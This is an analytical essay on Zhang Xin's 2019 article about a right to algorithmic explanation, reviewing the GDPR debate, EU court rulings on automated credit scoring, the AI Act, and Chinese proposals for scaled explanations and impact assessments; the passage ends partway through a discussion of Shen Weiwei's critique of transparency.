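# Zhang Xin's 2019 article on the right to algorithmic explanation and algorithm governance

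## The article and the dispute over the GDPR

A right to explanation (算法解释权 in Chinese) is a person's legal claim to learn how or why software reached a decision about them. It concerns automated decisions, those made without meaningful human involvement, such as when a bank's program turns down a loan or an employer's program rejects most job applications. Interest in such a right grew quickly after the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016. Lawyers disagreed, both before and after the regulation took effect in May 2018, about whether it contained a right to explanation.

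Zhang Xin (2019) took up the question with China in mind in *算法解释权与算法治理路径研究* (roughly, "The right to algorithmic explanation and paths for algorithm governance"). The article appeared in December in issue 6 of that year's Peking University Law Journal (中外法学), on pages 1425 to 1445. Its author is almost certainly the Xin Zhang who then taught at the law school of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing. The school's news item *Associate Professor Xin Zhang Gave a Lunch Talk at Harvard Law School* (UIBE Law, 2020) records that Zhang was an associate professor at the school in November 2019 and ran its research centre for the digital economy and legal innovation. The talk was about China's social credit system and how its pilot schemes turn information about people into scores, which is close to the article's subject.

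This account of the article's argument is based on its Chinese and English abstracts. Zhang gave three grounds for a right to algorithmic explanation. It respects the autonomy of users and other people whom an algorithm affects. It gives them a basis for "technological due process", meaning fair-procedure guarantees, such as notice and a chance to object, applied to decisions made by software. It also keeps the operators of algorithms from making others bear the harm. Zhang concluded that the wording of the GDPR creates only a limited and weakened right, which other parts of the regulation reinforce in practice. For China, Zhang wanted a right whose requirements vary with the setting, within a wider system of governance.

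The verdict on Europe puts Zhang between two camps that had been arguing since 2017, over a handful of phrases.

### The provisions

In the GDPR, the data subject is the person whose data are processed, and the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The regulation's numbered articles are legally binding. The recitals in its preamble give the legislators' reasons and help courts interpret the articles, but nobody can enforce a recital on its own.

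| Provision | When it applies | Words at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 (binding) | The controller must notify the person when it collects the data, or within about a month if the data came from someone else | "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the "significance" and "envisaged consequences" of the processing |
| Article 15 (binding) | The person asks the controller for access | The same words |
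| Article 22(1) (binding) | Software alone makes a decision with legal effects, or effects of similar weight | A right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" |
| Article 22(3) (binding) | The controller makes such a decision anyway, because a contract requires it or the person has consented | "at least the right to obtain human intervention", to express a view and "to contest the decision" |
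| Recital 71 (not binding) | Guidance on Article 22 | The same safeguards, plus a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" |

Article 22 therefore restricts solely automated decisions, with exceptions for contract, consent and authorisation by national or EU law. Articles 13 to 15 require the controller to provide the "meaningful information" at least where it makes decisions of the kind described in Article 22(1), or where such decisions use sensitive data under Article 22(4). The word "explanation" appears only in the recital.

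### An illustration: the refused loan

A hypothetical bank uses software that starts every loan applicant at 680 points, subtracts 90 for a late payment in the past two years and 20 for a job held less than a year, and refuses anyone who scores below 600. An applicant with one recent late payment and a new job scores 570 and is refused.

Before applying, this person could have read a notice saying that software scores all applications on payment history and employment, and that a low score means a refusal or a higher interest rate. Every applicant gets the same notice. After the refusal, the bank could also explain that the score was 570, and that the late payment lowered it by 90 points and the new job by 20. Only this later explanation shows the applicant what mattered. With a longer time in the job, the score would have been 590, which would still have meant a refusal. Without the late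 payment, it would have been 660. If the late payment belongs in another customer's file, the applicant now knows exactly what to contest.

The terms for this difference come from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's 2017 article *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist*, which uses a credit-scoring system as its own example. They separated explanations of "system functionality" (a system's general logic, purpose and expected effects) from explanations of "specific decisions" (the reasons and individual circumstances behind one result). They also distinguished explanations given before a decision (ex ante) from those given after it (ex post). An ex ante explanation can cover only the system, because there is no decision yet to give reasons for, while an ex post explanation can cover both the system and the decision. They made an exception for simple models that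 the controller discloses fully, because people can then predict their own results in advance. For example, applicants could calculate their own scores if the invented bank published its table of points.

### The case for a mere right to be informed

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation, and government bodies and journalists were soon making similar claims. Wachter and colleagues replied that the GDPR would give people notice but not reasons. They called this a "right to be informed".

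Article 22(3) names three safeguards: human intervention, a hearing and a way to contest the decision. Explanation appears only in Recital 71, and the European Court of Justice held in 1989 that a recital may throw light on a legal rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". Recitals help where an article is ambiguous, but Wachter and colleagues saw no ambiguity in the minimum that Article 22(3) sets. In their view, a controller that provides the three safeguards has complied. They also argued that, since regulators can fine controllers for breaching their duties, it would be unfair to the companies and offend the rule of law to impose fines for a duty that nobody had clearly laid down beforehand.

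They then examined the drafts of the regulation. The European Commission's 2012 proposal contained no right to explanation. The European Parliament's 2013 version put one into the binding text, in the article that later became Article 22. In 2014 the Council, which represents the member states, suggested moving the explanation to a recital, which is not binding, and the final regulation followed the Council. The legislators had therefore considered a binding right and chosen not to adopt it. This is the hardest part of the argument to answer, at least for anyone who wants to find the right in Article 22.

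For Articles 13 and 14, the objection is about timing. The controller must give notice around the time it collects the data, normally before it has made any decision, so the notice can describe only the system. Article 15 is a harder case for Wachter and colleagues, as they admitted, because a person can ask for access at any time, including the day after a refusal. They replied that Article 15 repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, including "envisaged consequences". That phrase refers to the future, they argued, because a controller cannot sensibly envisage the consequences of a decision it has already made. They concluded that Article 15 gives access only to the same general account of the system.

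This last step looks weaker than the others. "Envisaged" describes the consequences, not the logic, and a refused applicant may still want to know how a low score will affect the next application. Wachter and colleagues also accepted that courts might one day read a duty to explain into the "suitable measures" that Article 22(3) requires. They warned that the regulation "runs the risk of being toothless" and proposed legislative steps to strengthen it.

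### The case for a fuller right

Later the same year Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, argued that both earlier papers gave too little attention to the most important words in the regulation, "meaningful information about the logic involved" in Articles 13 to 15. They based the right to explanation on this phrase, and especially on the word "meaningful". They conceded that the right cannot be derived from Article 22 itself, which removes much of the force of the argument from the drafting history.

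Selbst and Powles said the information must be meaningful to the data subject, who is a human being and presumably not an engineer. On their reading, the test should be whether the information lets the person do something, such as contest the decision under Article 22(3). At the least, it should enable people to use their rights under the GDPR and human rights law. Someone who has been refused a loan, for example, should understand the decision well enough to judge whether they have a claim for discrimination. Beyond that minimum, Selbst and Powles wanted flexibility, because a fixed rule, such as one requiring controllers always to list the principal factors, might shut out useful systems that their makers can explain in some other way. They found support in the German and French versions of the regulation, which use *aussagekräftige* (informative) and *utiles* (useful) for "meaningful".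 They treated only their first point, that the information must be meaningful to the person concerned, as beyond doubt, and offered the rest as arguments.

Selbst and Powles also attacked the distinction between systems and decisions. A trained model is generally deterministic, meaning that the same inputs produce the same output, so anyone who fully understands the system and knows the input data also knows why it produced a given result. The invented bank, for example, applies the same table of points to every applicant, including the one with 570 points. Selbst and Powles doubted that a controller could often give a meaningful account of a system without also helping a person understand their own result. A list of factors without weights would help with spotting errors but would explain very little, while a decision tree that an ordinary person could follow would also show that person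 how their own case was decided.

The argument from determinism is right about software, but it settles less about the law than it seems to, because neither side thinks that the GDPR requires complete disclosure of a model. If the controller may withhold some details, its notice can still leave out the reasons for a decision. The bank can name payment history and employment without disclosing the 90 and the 20. Whether it has then complied depends on how much "meaningful" requires, which the argument does not tell us. Selbst and Powles saw two ways to read "envisaged consequences". The phrase could be a separate item about later effects, such as the interest rate, or a sign that the controller must explain how its logic treats this particular person. They did not choose between these readings and made no claim about how far the right extends.

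Their complaint about labels is easier to accept. Wachter and colleagues described the right to be informed as a limited right to explanation of how a system functions, yet they chose a title denying that any such right exists. This invites misuse, and Selbst and Powles predicted that the first company to face a lawsuit would cite the title.

In *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists*, Malgieri and Comandé (2017) read Articles 13 to 15 and Article 22 as one system. They began with decisions on mortgages and insurance prices, and with the worry that people, and sometimes even the controller, cannot understand the algorithms behind them. They proposed a standard of "legibility", which combines transparency with comprehensibility. Under this standard, a person should be able to understand both the "architecture" of the processing (how the controller has built it) and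 its "implementation" (how the controller uses it). They recommended that controllers run a legibility test on their own systems to comply.

They also questioned how to read the word "solely" in Article 22(1), on which the scheme's reach depends. Selbst and Powles noted that, on the narrow reading suggested by Wachter and colleagues, even trivial human involvement, such as a clerk at the bank approving every refusal without looking at it, might take the decision outside Article 22. The duty to give meaningful information could then no longer apply. Malgieri and Comandé held that a decision can still count as solely automated when human involvement is nominal. They also read "significant effects" broadly, to include price discrimination and manipulative marketing. They accepted that trade secrets might limit what a person can see, but held that the law generally favours data protection rights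 where the two conflict.

### What the authorities made of it

The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, advised companies to find simple ways to tell people the rationale behind a decision or "the criteria relied on in reaching the decision", without necessarily disclosing the full algorithm (University of Oxford Faculty of Law, 2018). Each camp could use this guidance, because "criteria" sounds like the general notice and "in reaching the decision" sounds like reasons given afterwards.

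*試析「一般資料保護規則」下自動化決策的解釋權爭議* (Zheng Yiting, 2021), a later Chinese-language overview from Taiwan, counted this guidance on the opponents' side. It also gives the supporters' strongest argument from Article 22(3). A controller must provide "at least" the three safeguards listed there, so the list is a minimum, and Recital 71 suggests what else might be added. Supporters also argue that people cannot contest a decision, or bring much evidence about it to a court, without knowing its grounds. Opponents reply that a person without technical training may not understand the reasons even after receiving them. This objection concerns how useful a right to explanation would be and does not settle whether the law contains one.

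The EU's Court of Justice had not settled that question when Zhang wrote. It ruled in February 2025, in a case about an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that "meaningful information about the logic involved" in Article 15 entitles a person to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the controller actually applied to their data to reach a specific result. It thus based the right on Article 15, as Selbst and Powles had.

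## How Zhang Xin read the GDPR

The European lawyers argued mainly about whether the right to explanation existed. Zhang also gave reasons for having such a right, and not all of those reasons support the same kind of explanation.

### Autonomy, procedure and cost

Zhang's abstract mentions respect for people's autonomy only in a phrase. An Jincheng (2023) developed a similar thought at length in *算法透明层次论* (roughly, "The levels of algorithmic transparency"), also using a borrower as the example. Applicants who do not know how a bank's software judges them cannot predict the result or get useful feedback from a refusal, so they cannot adjust. An holds that this interrupts the free development of their personality, which people form partly through the responses of others. Zhang may not make this argument, but it suggests that to serve autonomy, an explanation must give people reasons they can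 act on. A customer of the invented bank who learns that a late payment counts for two years can wait and apply again. An explanation does less for someone refused because of a fact they cannot change.

An also distinguishes the value of transparency as a tool from its value in itself. If transparency is only a tool for catching errors, a better tool can replace it. Autonomy seems to be the only one of Zhang's reasons that escapes this objection. Perfect auditing might remove every mistake from the bank's records, but an applicant the bank turned down would still not know why.

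The phrase "technological due process" is the title of a 2008 article by the American law professor Danielle Citron about government agencies that hand decisions to software. A chance to object is little use to applicants who are told only "refused", because they have nothing to answer. To support an objection, an explanation has to address the particular decision and arrive in time for a challenge.

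Zhang wrote of "users", which suggests the argument covers commercial platforms as well as public offices. Requiring due process of companies needs some defence, since a bank is normally freer to turn people away than a benefits office. The GDPR had already required some of it, because the safeguards in Article 22(3) bind private companies too.

The last reason is that the costs of algorithmic harm are, in the words of the Chinese abstract, pushed outwards and dispersed (外化和弥散). Suppose the invented bank handles 10,000 applications a year and wrongly refuses 50 because of misfiled records. The bank loses a little interest but saves the wages of the clerks who would have checked the files. The 50 applicants borrow elsewhere at a higher rate or go without, and few will sue over losses of that size. A duty to explain moves part of the cost back to the bank, which must record its reasons, answer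 questions and correct its files. It also gives the applicants evidence, since, as An notes, transparency can help show that an algorithm's decision caused a particular harm.

This works only if people ask, however, and when harm is spread over many people, each has little reason to. An's own example suggests that publicity can be a remedy instead. Press reports alleged that the delivery company Meituan used software that set punishing delivery times for its couriers and endangered road safety. An thinks that legal liability would have been hard to establish, but Meituan disclosed and improved the algorithm anyway to protect its public image. A private explanation to one courier probably would not have led to this. To stop companies from spreading small harms over many people, an individual right needs to be combined with other measures.

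### A weak right with supports

Zhang reads the GDPR at two levels, legislation and implementation, which the Chinese abstract separates more clearly than the English one. As legislation, the regulation contains a right to explanation in a "limited and weakened" form. In implementation, data subjects' other rights and the data protection impact assessment (a study of risks that an organisation must make before some uses of data) reinforce that right.

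The refused borrower's case illustrates the first of these supports, using the rights that seem most relevant. Under Article 15, the borrower can ask for a copy of the personal data the bank holds, and the bank normally has a month to reply. The copy wrongly shows a late payment. Article 16 lets the borrower have inaccurate data corrected, and Article 18 lets the borrower restrict the bank's use of the entry while the bank checks it. Once the bank deletes the late payment, the score rises above the pass mark. If the bank does not reconsider the refusal on its own, the borrower can demand human intervention under Article 22(3) or complain to the data protection authority under Article 77.

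The bank did not have to explain its decision at any point in this sequence. That supports Zhang's view that the surrounding rights can make up for a weak right to explanation. But the example is easy because the file has only one false entry, and the borrower recognises it at once. In a file with 300 entries, the borrower might correct several harmless mistakes and miss the one that mattered. The rights of access and correction also don't prevent an unjustified refusal when the data is accurate but the rule is bad, for example if the bank has no good reason to take 20 points from people in new jobs.

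The impact assessment is better suited to that problem. Article 35 requires one when processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, and specifically when an organisation bases significant decisions on systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people. Credit scoring is a standard example. The controller must describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out measures to address them. Where appropriate, it must seek the views of the people concerned. If a high risk would remain, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before starting.

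Before scoring anyone, the invented bank would therefore have to ask what happens when a record lands in the wrong file and whether the 20 points are justified. Checking customers' identities at this stage might keep the borrower from being refused. Article 35 is also broader than Article 22 in one respect, because it covers decisions "based on" automated evaluation, even if they are not based solely on it.

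The assessment's weakness is that the borrower has no right to see it. Controllers write it about their own systems, and the GDPR does not require them to publish it. An authority investigating a complaint can demand the assessment, but the borrower benefits only if the authority acts. The assessment makes mistaken or arbitrary decisions less likely, but it does not give borrowers the reason they were refused. It therefore does more to keep harm from spreading than to protect autonomy.

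### Kaminski and Casey on the same system

Others had already moved the discussion from the wording of a few articles to the regulation as a whole. In *The Next Chapter in the GDPR's "Right to Explanation" Debate*, Casey (2018) complained that participants had searched one chapter for a revolutionary right and overlooked the new powers that two other chapters gave data protection authorities. These authorities can investigate companies, order changes and impose fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover for the most serious breaches. Casey inferred that the authorities' interpretation of the right would matter most in practice, and that they had already given it. Vogl, Farhangi and Casey (2018) presented the argument to a wider audience in *Rethinking Explainable Machines*.

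Casey accepted that the right might not require a complete explanation of each decision. In Casey's view, its force came from being combined with algorithm audits and "data protection by design", the duty under Article 25 to build safeguards into a system from the start. Zhang similarly described a modest right backed by strong supporting measures. But Casey found an "unambiguous" right to explanation in the GDPR, while Zhang counted unclear wording among its faults. Zhang's description was safer in 2019, because the authorities' guidance does not bind the courts. Casey also expected European practice to become the standard for companies outside the EU, whereas Zhang wanted China to design its own version.

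In *The Right to Explanation, Explained*, Kaminski (2019) argued that the dispute had obscured a significant system of "algorithmic accountability", or laws governing decision-making by complex algorithms. Kaminski held that this system includes a right to explanation and could become broader, stronger and deeper than the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, Kaminski and Malgieri (2019) then divided the regulation's tools into "systemic governance" and individual rights, which make a decision understandable to the person concerned. They focused particularly on the impact assessment.

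One of Zhang's two supports falls on each side of that division. Despite the similarity, Zhang may have reached the idea independently. Kaminski and Malgieri posted their paper only in October 2019, two months before Zhang's article appeared, and anyone who read past Article 22 could have found Article 35 without it.

### Narrow scope

Zhang criticised the European scheme for its incomplete structure, unclear wording and overly narrow scope. The abstracts give no examples of these faults, so readers have to look for them in the provisions. Later law has addressed the narrow scope more than the other two faults.

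In 2019 the obvious restriction was the word "solely" in Article 22(1). A company could try to escape the article by adding a nominal human check or by dividing the process between two firms. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered the second tactic in the case usually called SCHUFA, after a German credit agency. As Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, this was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22, more than five years after the GDPR took effect.

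A lender refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA for information about the logic behind the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its customers made the decisions. On that view, OQ had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA had not made the decision and the lender did not know the logic behind the score.

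In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU closed this gap by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. The Court reasoned that a narrower reading would let companies get round Article 22 and leave people without protection. The agency that calculates the score is therefore responsible for it under Article 22.

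That is a substantial answer to Zhang, but it depends on how strongly the lender relies on the score. If a loan officer also weighs payslips and a conversation with the applicant, the decision may still fall outside Article 22, even if the score was the deciding factor.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers some of those cases. It gives a person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Software need not have made the decision alone, so the loan officer's refusal could qualify. The applicant would ask the lender, which used the system, for the explanation.

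Article 86 applies only to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes assessing people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants, and pricing life and health insurance, but not pricing car insurance. The system must also count as AI. If employees of the invented bank wrote its table of points by hand, the table probably falls outside the Act, which is not meant to cover software that only executes rules set entirely by people. The GDPR alone would then cover the simplest scoring systems, which are also the easiest to explain.

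Under the Act as adopted, Article 86 would apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, on which Article 86 depends. A companion proposal would rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR to state when companies may make solely automated decisions. They could do so when the decision is necessary for a contract, even if a human could have made it. This would give lenders more freedom to automate without removing the right to contest the result. Both proposals needed the agreement of the Parliament and the Council.

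### Unclear wording

SCHUFA settled who must provide an explanation but, as the law firm Arthur Cox observed, did not determine the scope of the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU considered that phrase in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case. A mobile phone operator had refused CK a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

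The Court linked the information under Article 15 to the right to contest a decision under Article 22(3). According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable a person "to understand and challenge the automated decision". A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that a controller could say how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result. The invented bank could comply by telling the borrower that the loan would have been approved without the late payment, but that a longer time in the job would not have led to approval.

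This resolves most of the complaint about Article 15. A controller can no longer satisfy a refused applicant with the general notice it gives everyone. Some vagueness remains, because the Court offered its example as one possibility, and a model with thousands of interacting variables may allow many such statements, some of them unhelpful. More cases will also be needed to clarify "similarly significant" effects and "draws strongly".

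Trade secrets also remain a reason the borrower cannot know in advance how much they will learn. If a controller believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The controller therefore cannot settle the matter just by claiming secrecy.

### Incomplete structure

The complaint about structure has held up best. The GDPR still spreads the material for an explanation over Articles 13 to 15, Article 22, a recital and Article 35, and the Court has connected only some of them. The detailed explanation is available only on request, so it reaches only people who know they can ask. No provision requires controllers to turn their impact assessments into something a refused applicant can read. Kaminski and Malgieri wanted controllers to use the assessment to produce explanations at several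 levels, which would fill this gap, but they proposed this as good practice. Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*, instead treats Article 25's duty of data protection by design as the way to implement the right. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a further right, but only where EU law does not already provide one.

Enforcement, which Zhang saw as the regulation's strength, can also be slow. CK won before the Austrian data protection authority and a federal court, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the result, declined to do so, saying that Dun & Bradstreet had disclosed enough. CK challenged that refusal, and in February 2022 the Vienna court referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which answered them three years later.

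## What the right can do, and what Zhang proposed around it

Few people would fight for years over a refused phone contract, as CK did, so a country designing its own right to explanation has to decide how much to expect of the right and what else should keep algorithms in check. Zhang made four proposals for China:

- settle the place and function of the right within algorithm governance;
- define the conditions for using it and its core content;
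- scale the explanation to the algorithm's "social embeddedness" (社会嵌入性) and field of use;
- combine controls inside organisations with oversight from outside.

The abstract states the first two only as tasks. An later proposed one way to carry them out, based on shareholders' right under China's Company Law to inspect a company's account books. The company must answer within 15 days and give reasons if it refuses, and the shareholder can then go to court. An wanted a similar mix of strict procedure and flexible content for algorithms. People would ask in writing and specify what they want explained. The organisation would have to identify itself and describe the algorithm's effects, but it could withhold technical details of the model if it gave a proper reason. It would normally have to answer questions about the person's own case, such as why they got this result and what would have changed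 it.

Under An's scheme, the invented bank would have to tell the refused borrower about the late payment and the new job. It might not have to explain how its statisticians arrived at 90 points for the late payment and 20 for the new job. The right would help people understand and contest their own results, but some other control would have to deal with bad rules.

### How much explanation

Zhang's abstract doesn't define "social embeddedness", but the term most naturally means how deeply an algorithm is built into social life. The example systems in this table are not Zhang's.

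| Illustration | Place in social life | Explanation that might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Film recommender | Viewers can ignore a bad suggestion and lose an evening at most | A line such as "because you watched two crime dramas", and a way to turn the feature off |
| Credit score | Banks, landlords and phone companies may all rely on it | On request, what lowered the score, by how much, and which changes would have led to approval |
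| Welfare decision | Applicants may depend on the money and have no other provider | Reasons and facts sent with every refusal, and an official who can reconsider it |

Embeddedness and field of use can lead to different assessments of the same algorithm. A video platform with 300 million users is deeply embedded, even though each suggestion it makes is trivial. A welfare program in one small city affects few people but may decide whether they can pay the rent. Zhang named both criteria, which suggests that neither is enough alone.

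Embeddedness can also change while the software stays the same. A score that one bank uses for car loans matters more once landlords and phone companies start buying it, and under Zhang's approach the duty to explain would presumably grow with each new use. The EU would have to amend its list of high-risk systems to make the same adjustment. But a sliding scale could easily be as unclear as the GDPR wording that Zhang criticised, since companies would have to guess where they stand on it.

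Other Chinese scholars have proposed different rules. Liu Ye (2023), in *揭开"算法的面纱"* (roughly, "Lifting the veil of the algorithm"), varied who receives the information as well as how much they receive. Depending on the setting, an organisation would notify particular people, publish the information or file it with the authorities. Yang Jianxun (2026), in *算法解释权场景化配置的公私法区分与合作* (roughly, "Public and private law in fitting the right to explanation to its setting"), separated public, private and mixed uses. Anyone whose basic rights suffer directly or indirectly from a public use could claim an explanation. For a private use, the person would need a specific legal relationship with the decision-maker, and their interests would have to be significantly affected. Yang's test is easier to apply than embeddedness because it is usually clear whether a government office or a company made a decision,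 though platforms fall in between.

Ding (2022), in *On the Legal Regulation of Algorithms*, argued for scaling by criticising the usual tools. Ding argued that disclosure may be technically impossible or meaningless to recipients, may help users game the system, and may infringe intellectual property. Individual data rights are hard to exercise, and excessive ones make it difficult for big data and algorithms to operate effectively. Ding blamed lawmakers for using these tools mechanically and neglecting the settings in which algorithms work, and proposed regulating case by case, according to who is using the algorithm, on whom or what, and in which field. Ding objected more to uniform rules than to explanation, and Zhang could accept most of the criticism.

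### Assessing the algorithm first

Each system still has to be placed on the scale, which could be done through an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured review of an algorithm's likely effects on people and society that is not limited to data protection. Zhang's 2019 article listed the term as a keyword. In 2021 Zhang published an article on the subject, *算法影响评估制度的构建机理与中国方案* (roughly, "How algorithmic impact assessment works, and a Chinese scheme"), in issue 2 of *Studies in Law and Business* (法商研究), drawing on experience in the United States and Canada. An cites this article for the point that different kinds of model call for different measures, so assessors need different information about each. This extends the idea of fitting the rules to the setting from explanations to assessments.

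Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since April 2019, bases the explanation a federal department must give on an impact assessment. Before using a system, the department must complete a questionnaire and publish the results. The answers determine the system's impact level, from I to IV. In the original version, a Level I system needed only a general explanation of common results, such as on a web page. At Level II, people who had been refused a benefit or service could ask for an explanation. At Levels III and IV, the department had to send an explanation with the refusal, and a human had to make the final decision. The invented welfare office could therefore work out its duties before it refused anyone, which removes much of the uncertainty in a sliding scale. But the directive does not bind banks or film platforms, and each department fills in its own questionnaire.

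American experience has been less encouraging. A 2019 bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, would have required large companies to assess their high-risk systems, but Congress did not pass it. An attributed the poor results of American assessments to a lack of compulsory sanctions, and wanted penalties for organisations that skip the required procedure. *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), an American law article, notes that assessments depend on expertise and information that only a system's creators have, a difficulty that penalties alone would not remove.

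That difficulty is a good argument for Zhang's last proposal. The English abstract refers to collaboration between "internal and external actors", and the Chinese one to technical governance that works from both inside and outside (内外兼具). The bank's engineers know how they built the table of points, but they have a reason to describe it favorably. A regulator has less reason to do that but knows only what the bank discloses. Each has to make up for the other's weakness, and how well this works depends on what the insiders must disclose.

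Operators in China may not have to disclose much. When An registered with the official algorithm filing system, it required the operator's identity and some basic facts about the algorithm, but the fields for the model and its training data were optional. Wang Yuxiao, Wu Shaoqing and Zhang Jingyi (2024), two of them at a government research institute, reported in *算法影响评估制度的实践路径分析* (roughly, "Practical paths for algorithmic impact assessment") that China's assessments covered too many kinds of systems and that their methods were not transparent enough. They recommended sorting algorithms by initial risk and concentrating on complex machine-learning systems. In a policy brief for a Tsinghua University research centre, Jia Kai regarded a February 2024 technical document on generative AI as the first from a national body to set out what a safety assessment should examine. The document covers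 training text, models and safety measures, but it is not binding.

Zhang (2024) returned to assessment in *算法公平的类型构建与制度实现* (roughly, "Types of algorithmic fairness and how to achieve them"), also in the Peking University Law Journal. Zhang found China's fairness rules unsystematic, hard to apply and short of tools. The paper proposed an impact assessment that considers necessity as well as legality, lists of protected characteristics that vary and change over time, and a consistent framework for reviewing discrimination.

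An individual explanation helps least with discrimination. The refused borrower can learn that a new job lowered their score by 20 points, but not whether the rule mainly affects women returning to work after having children. Finding out requires comparing thousands of applicants, which only the bank or an outside examiner with access to its files can do.

### Whether people can use an explanation

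Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale went further in their 2017 article *Slave to the Algorithm?*, warning of a "transparency fallacy" in which the law gives people a remedy that seems to empower them but changes little. They argued that most people lack the time, money and expertise to use the explanations they are likely to get. They compared this to online consent, where the law also relies on individuals to protect themselves and most people click "agree" without reading. They expected more from other parts of the GDPR, such as data protection impact assessments and certification schemes.

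Zhang also relied on impact assessments, so the disagreement is about how much effort the individual right deserves. The answer depends partly on what people do with explanations, and there is some Chinese evidence on this. For *算法悖论与制度因应* (roughly, "The algorithm paradox and institutional responses"), Xu Ke and Cheng Hua (2022) surveyed users of internet services in December 2021. They sent 15 million questionnaires through a survey platform and the payment app Alipay and received 6,941 valid replies.

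| Question | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Companies should explain their algorithms simply | 54.28% |
| Companies should explain them in detail | 38.49% |
| Companies do not need to explain them | 7.22% |
| Unclear whether companies use algorithms in their services | 55.98% |
| Know little or nothing of what the algorithms do and why | 64.98% |
| Know nothing of the relevant Chinese law | 30.83% |
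| Want a human to check a result they dispute | 76.48% |

Nearly everyone wanted an explanation, though most knew very little about what they wanted explained. They may still be able to use one, since ignorance is also a reason to ask. The survey's questions about rumours, vulgar material and other harmful content come closer to testing the transparency fallacy. Of the respondents, 53% had never reported such content to the company, and two thirds of those who had saw no less of it afterwards. Reporting is a different remedy from explanation, but it failed in the way Edwards and Veale described. However, 47% said they managed companies' requests for data and refused unreasonable ones, and more than 45% turned off personalised recommendations. People seem more willing to use a control that takes effect at once.

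The sample is a reason to treat the survey results with caution. Fewer than one in 2,000 questionnaires produced a valid reply, two thirds of the respondents were men, and only 4% were over 60. Xu and Cheng argued that the replies were still usable because they came from a wide range of people and the survey was aimed at those with real experience of algorithms. But people who choose to answer questions about algorithms are probably more interested in them than most, so the wider population may know less and want explanations less than the survey suggests. The questions also dealt mostly with shopping, video and social platforms, where people have less reason to study an explanation than they would after losing a mortgage.

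Xu and Cheng still proposed explanations, in several layers. Everyone would get the name and purpose of the main algorithms, those who want more would get the basic principles, and a person who disputes a result would get the data and features behind it and a human review. Their requirements increase when someone disputes a result, while Zhang's increase with the importance of the system, and the two approaches would be compatible. Xu and Cheng also wanted schools, companies and regulators to teach "algorithm literacy", because disclosure does little for people who cannot understand it.

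Shen Weiwei (2019) argued that last point much more forcefully in *算法透明原则的迷思* (roughly, "The myth of the algorithmic transparency principle"). The article appeared in issue 6 of that year's *Global Law Review* (环球法律评论), at about the same time as Zhang's, and was not a reply to it. Shen gave four reasons why a transparent algorithm may remain incomprehensible. Judges and ordinary users cannot read code. Complex systems consist of modules that interact unpredictably. Machine-learning systems keep changing, so a disclosed version may already be out of date. And a company can bury the important facts under irrelevant ones. Shen's example was AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players even though its engineers were amateurs at the game and could not have explained each of its moves.

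An replied to Shen in 2023 that the techniques had improved and that many models had never been opaque. Linear regression, for example, predicts a result from a weighted sum of factors, and Chinese pupils learn the method behind it in secondary school. For opaque models, An recommended counterfactual explanations, the kind that the EU's Court of Justice later suggested in CK's case. The bank can produce one by changing an item in the applicant's data and rerunning the model, without understanding its internal calculation. A model that keeps learning is less of an obstacle than Shen suggested, at least for a refused loan, because the bank only has to explain one past decision and can keep a copy of the version that made it.

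An's argument is the stronger one on the borrower's practical questions. But a counterfactual does not show whether the rule is good, and some of the other techniques An described are less exact. One of them fits a simple model to part of a complex model and explains the simple model, so the explanation is only as accurate as the fit.

An's other reply holds even if people can do nothing with the reasons. When somebody else makes a decision that affects our interests, An observed, we care about the process and the grounds as well as the result. An's example is the heroine of the film *The Story of Qiu Ju*, who goes from office to office seeking an account of a wrong done to her family. An saw the same wish in a lawyer from Nanjing who sued the shopping company Pinduoduo to make it disclose the algorithm behind a promotion in which users recruit friends to lower a price. People want to know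 that the company has treated them fairly and has not simply used them to find customers.

The argument from dignity answers the charge that explanations change little, if one accepts that giving people reasons is part of treating them with respect. But people who never ask get no explanation, and an explanation that the borrower cannot follow hardly shows respect. The argument therefore supports sending plain reasons with a serious refusal, as in the welfare illustration, more than it supports a right that depends on a written request.

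### Control before or after the harm

Shen's wider argument was that it is often neither feasible nor necessary to make designers or users of algorithms disclose their source code, data and results in advance. This was Shen's narrow definition of transparency. Publishing how an airport selects passengers for extra checks would help terrorists avoid them. Google once published its search ranking criteria, but stopped after worthless sites used them to climb the results. Disclosure can also expose private data and trade secrets. Shen accepted that voting machines were different, since knowing how a machine counts does not by itself let voters change the count.

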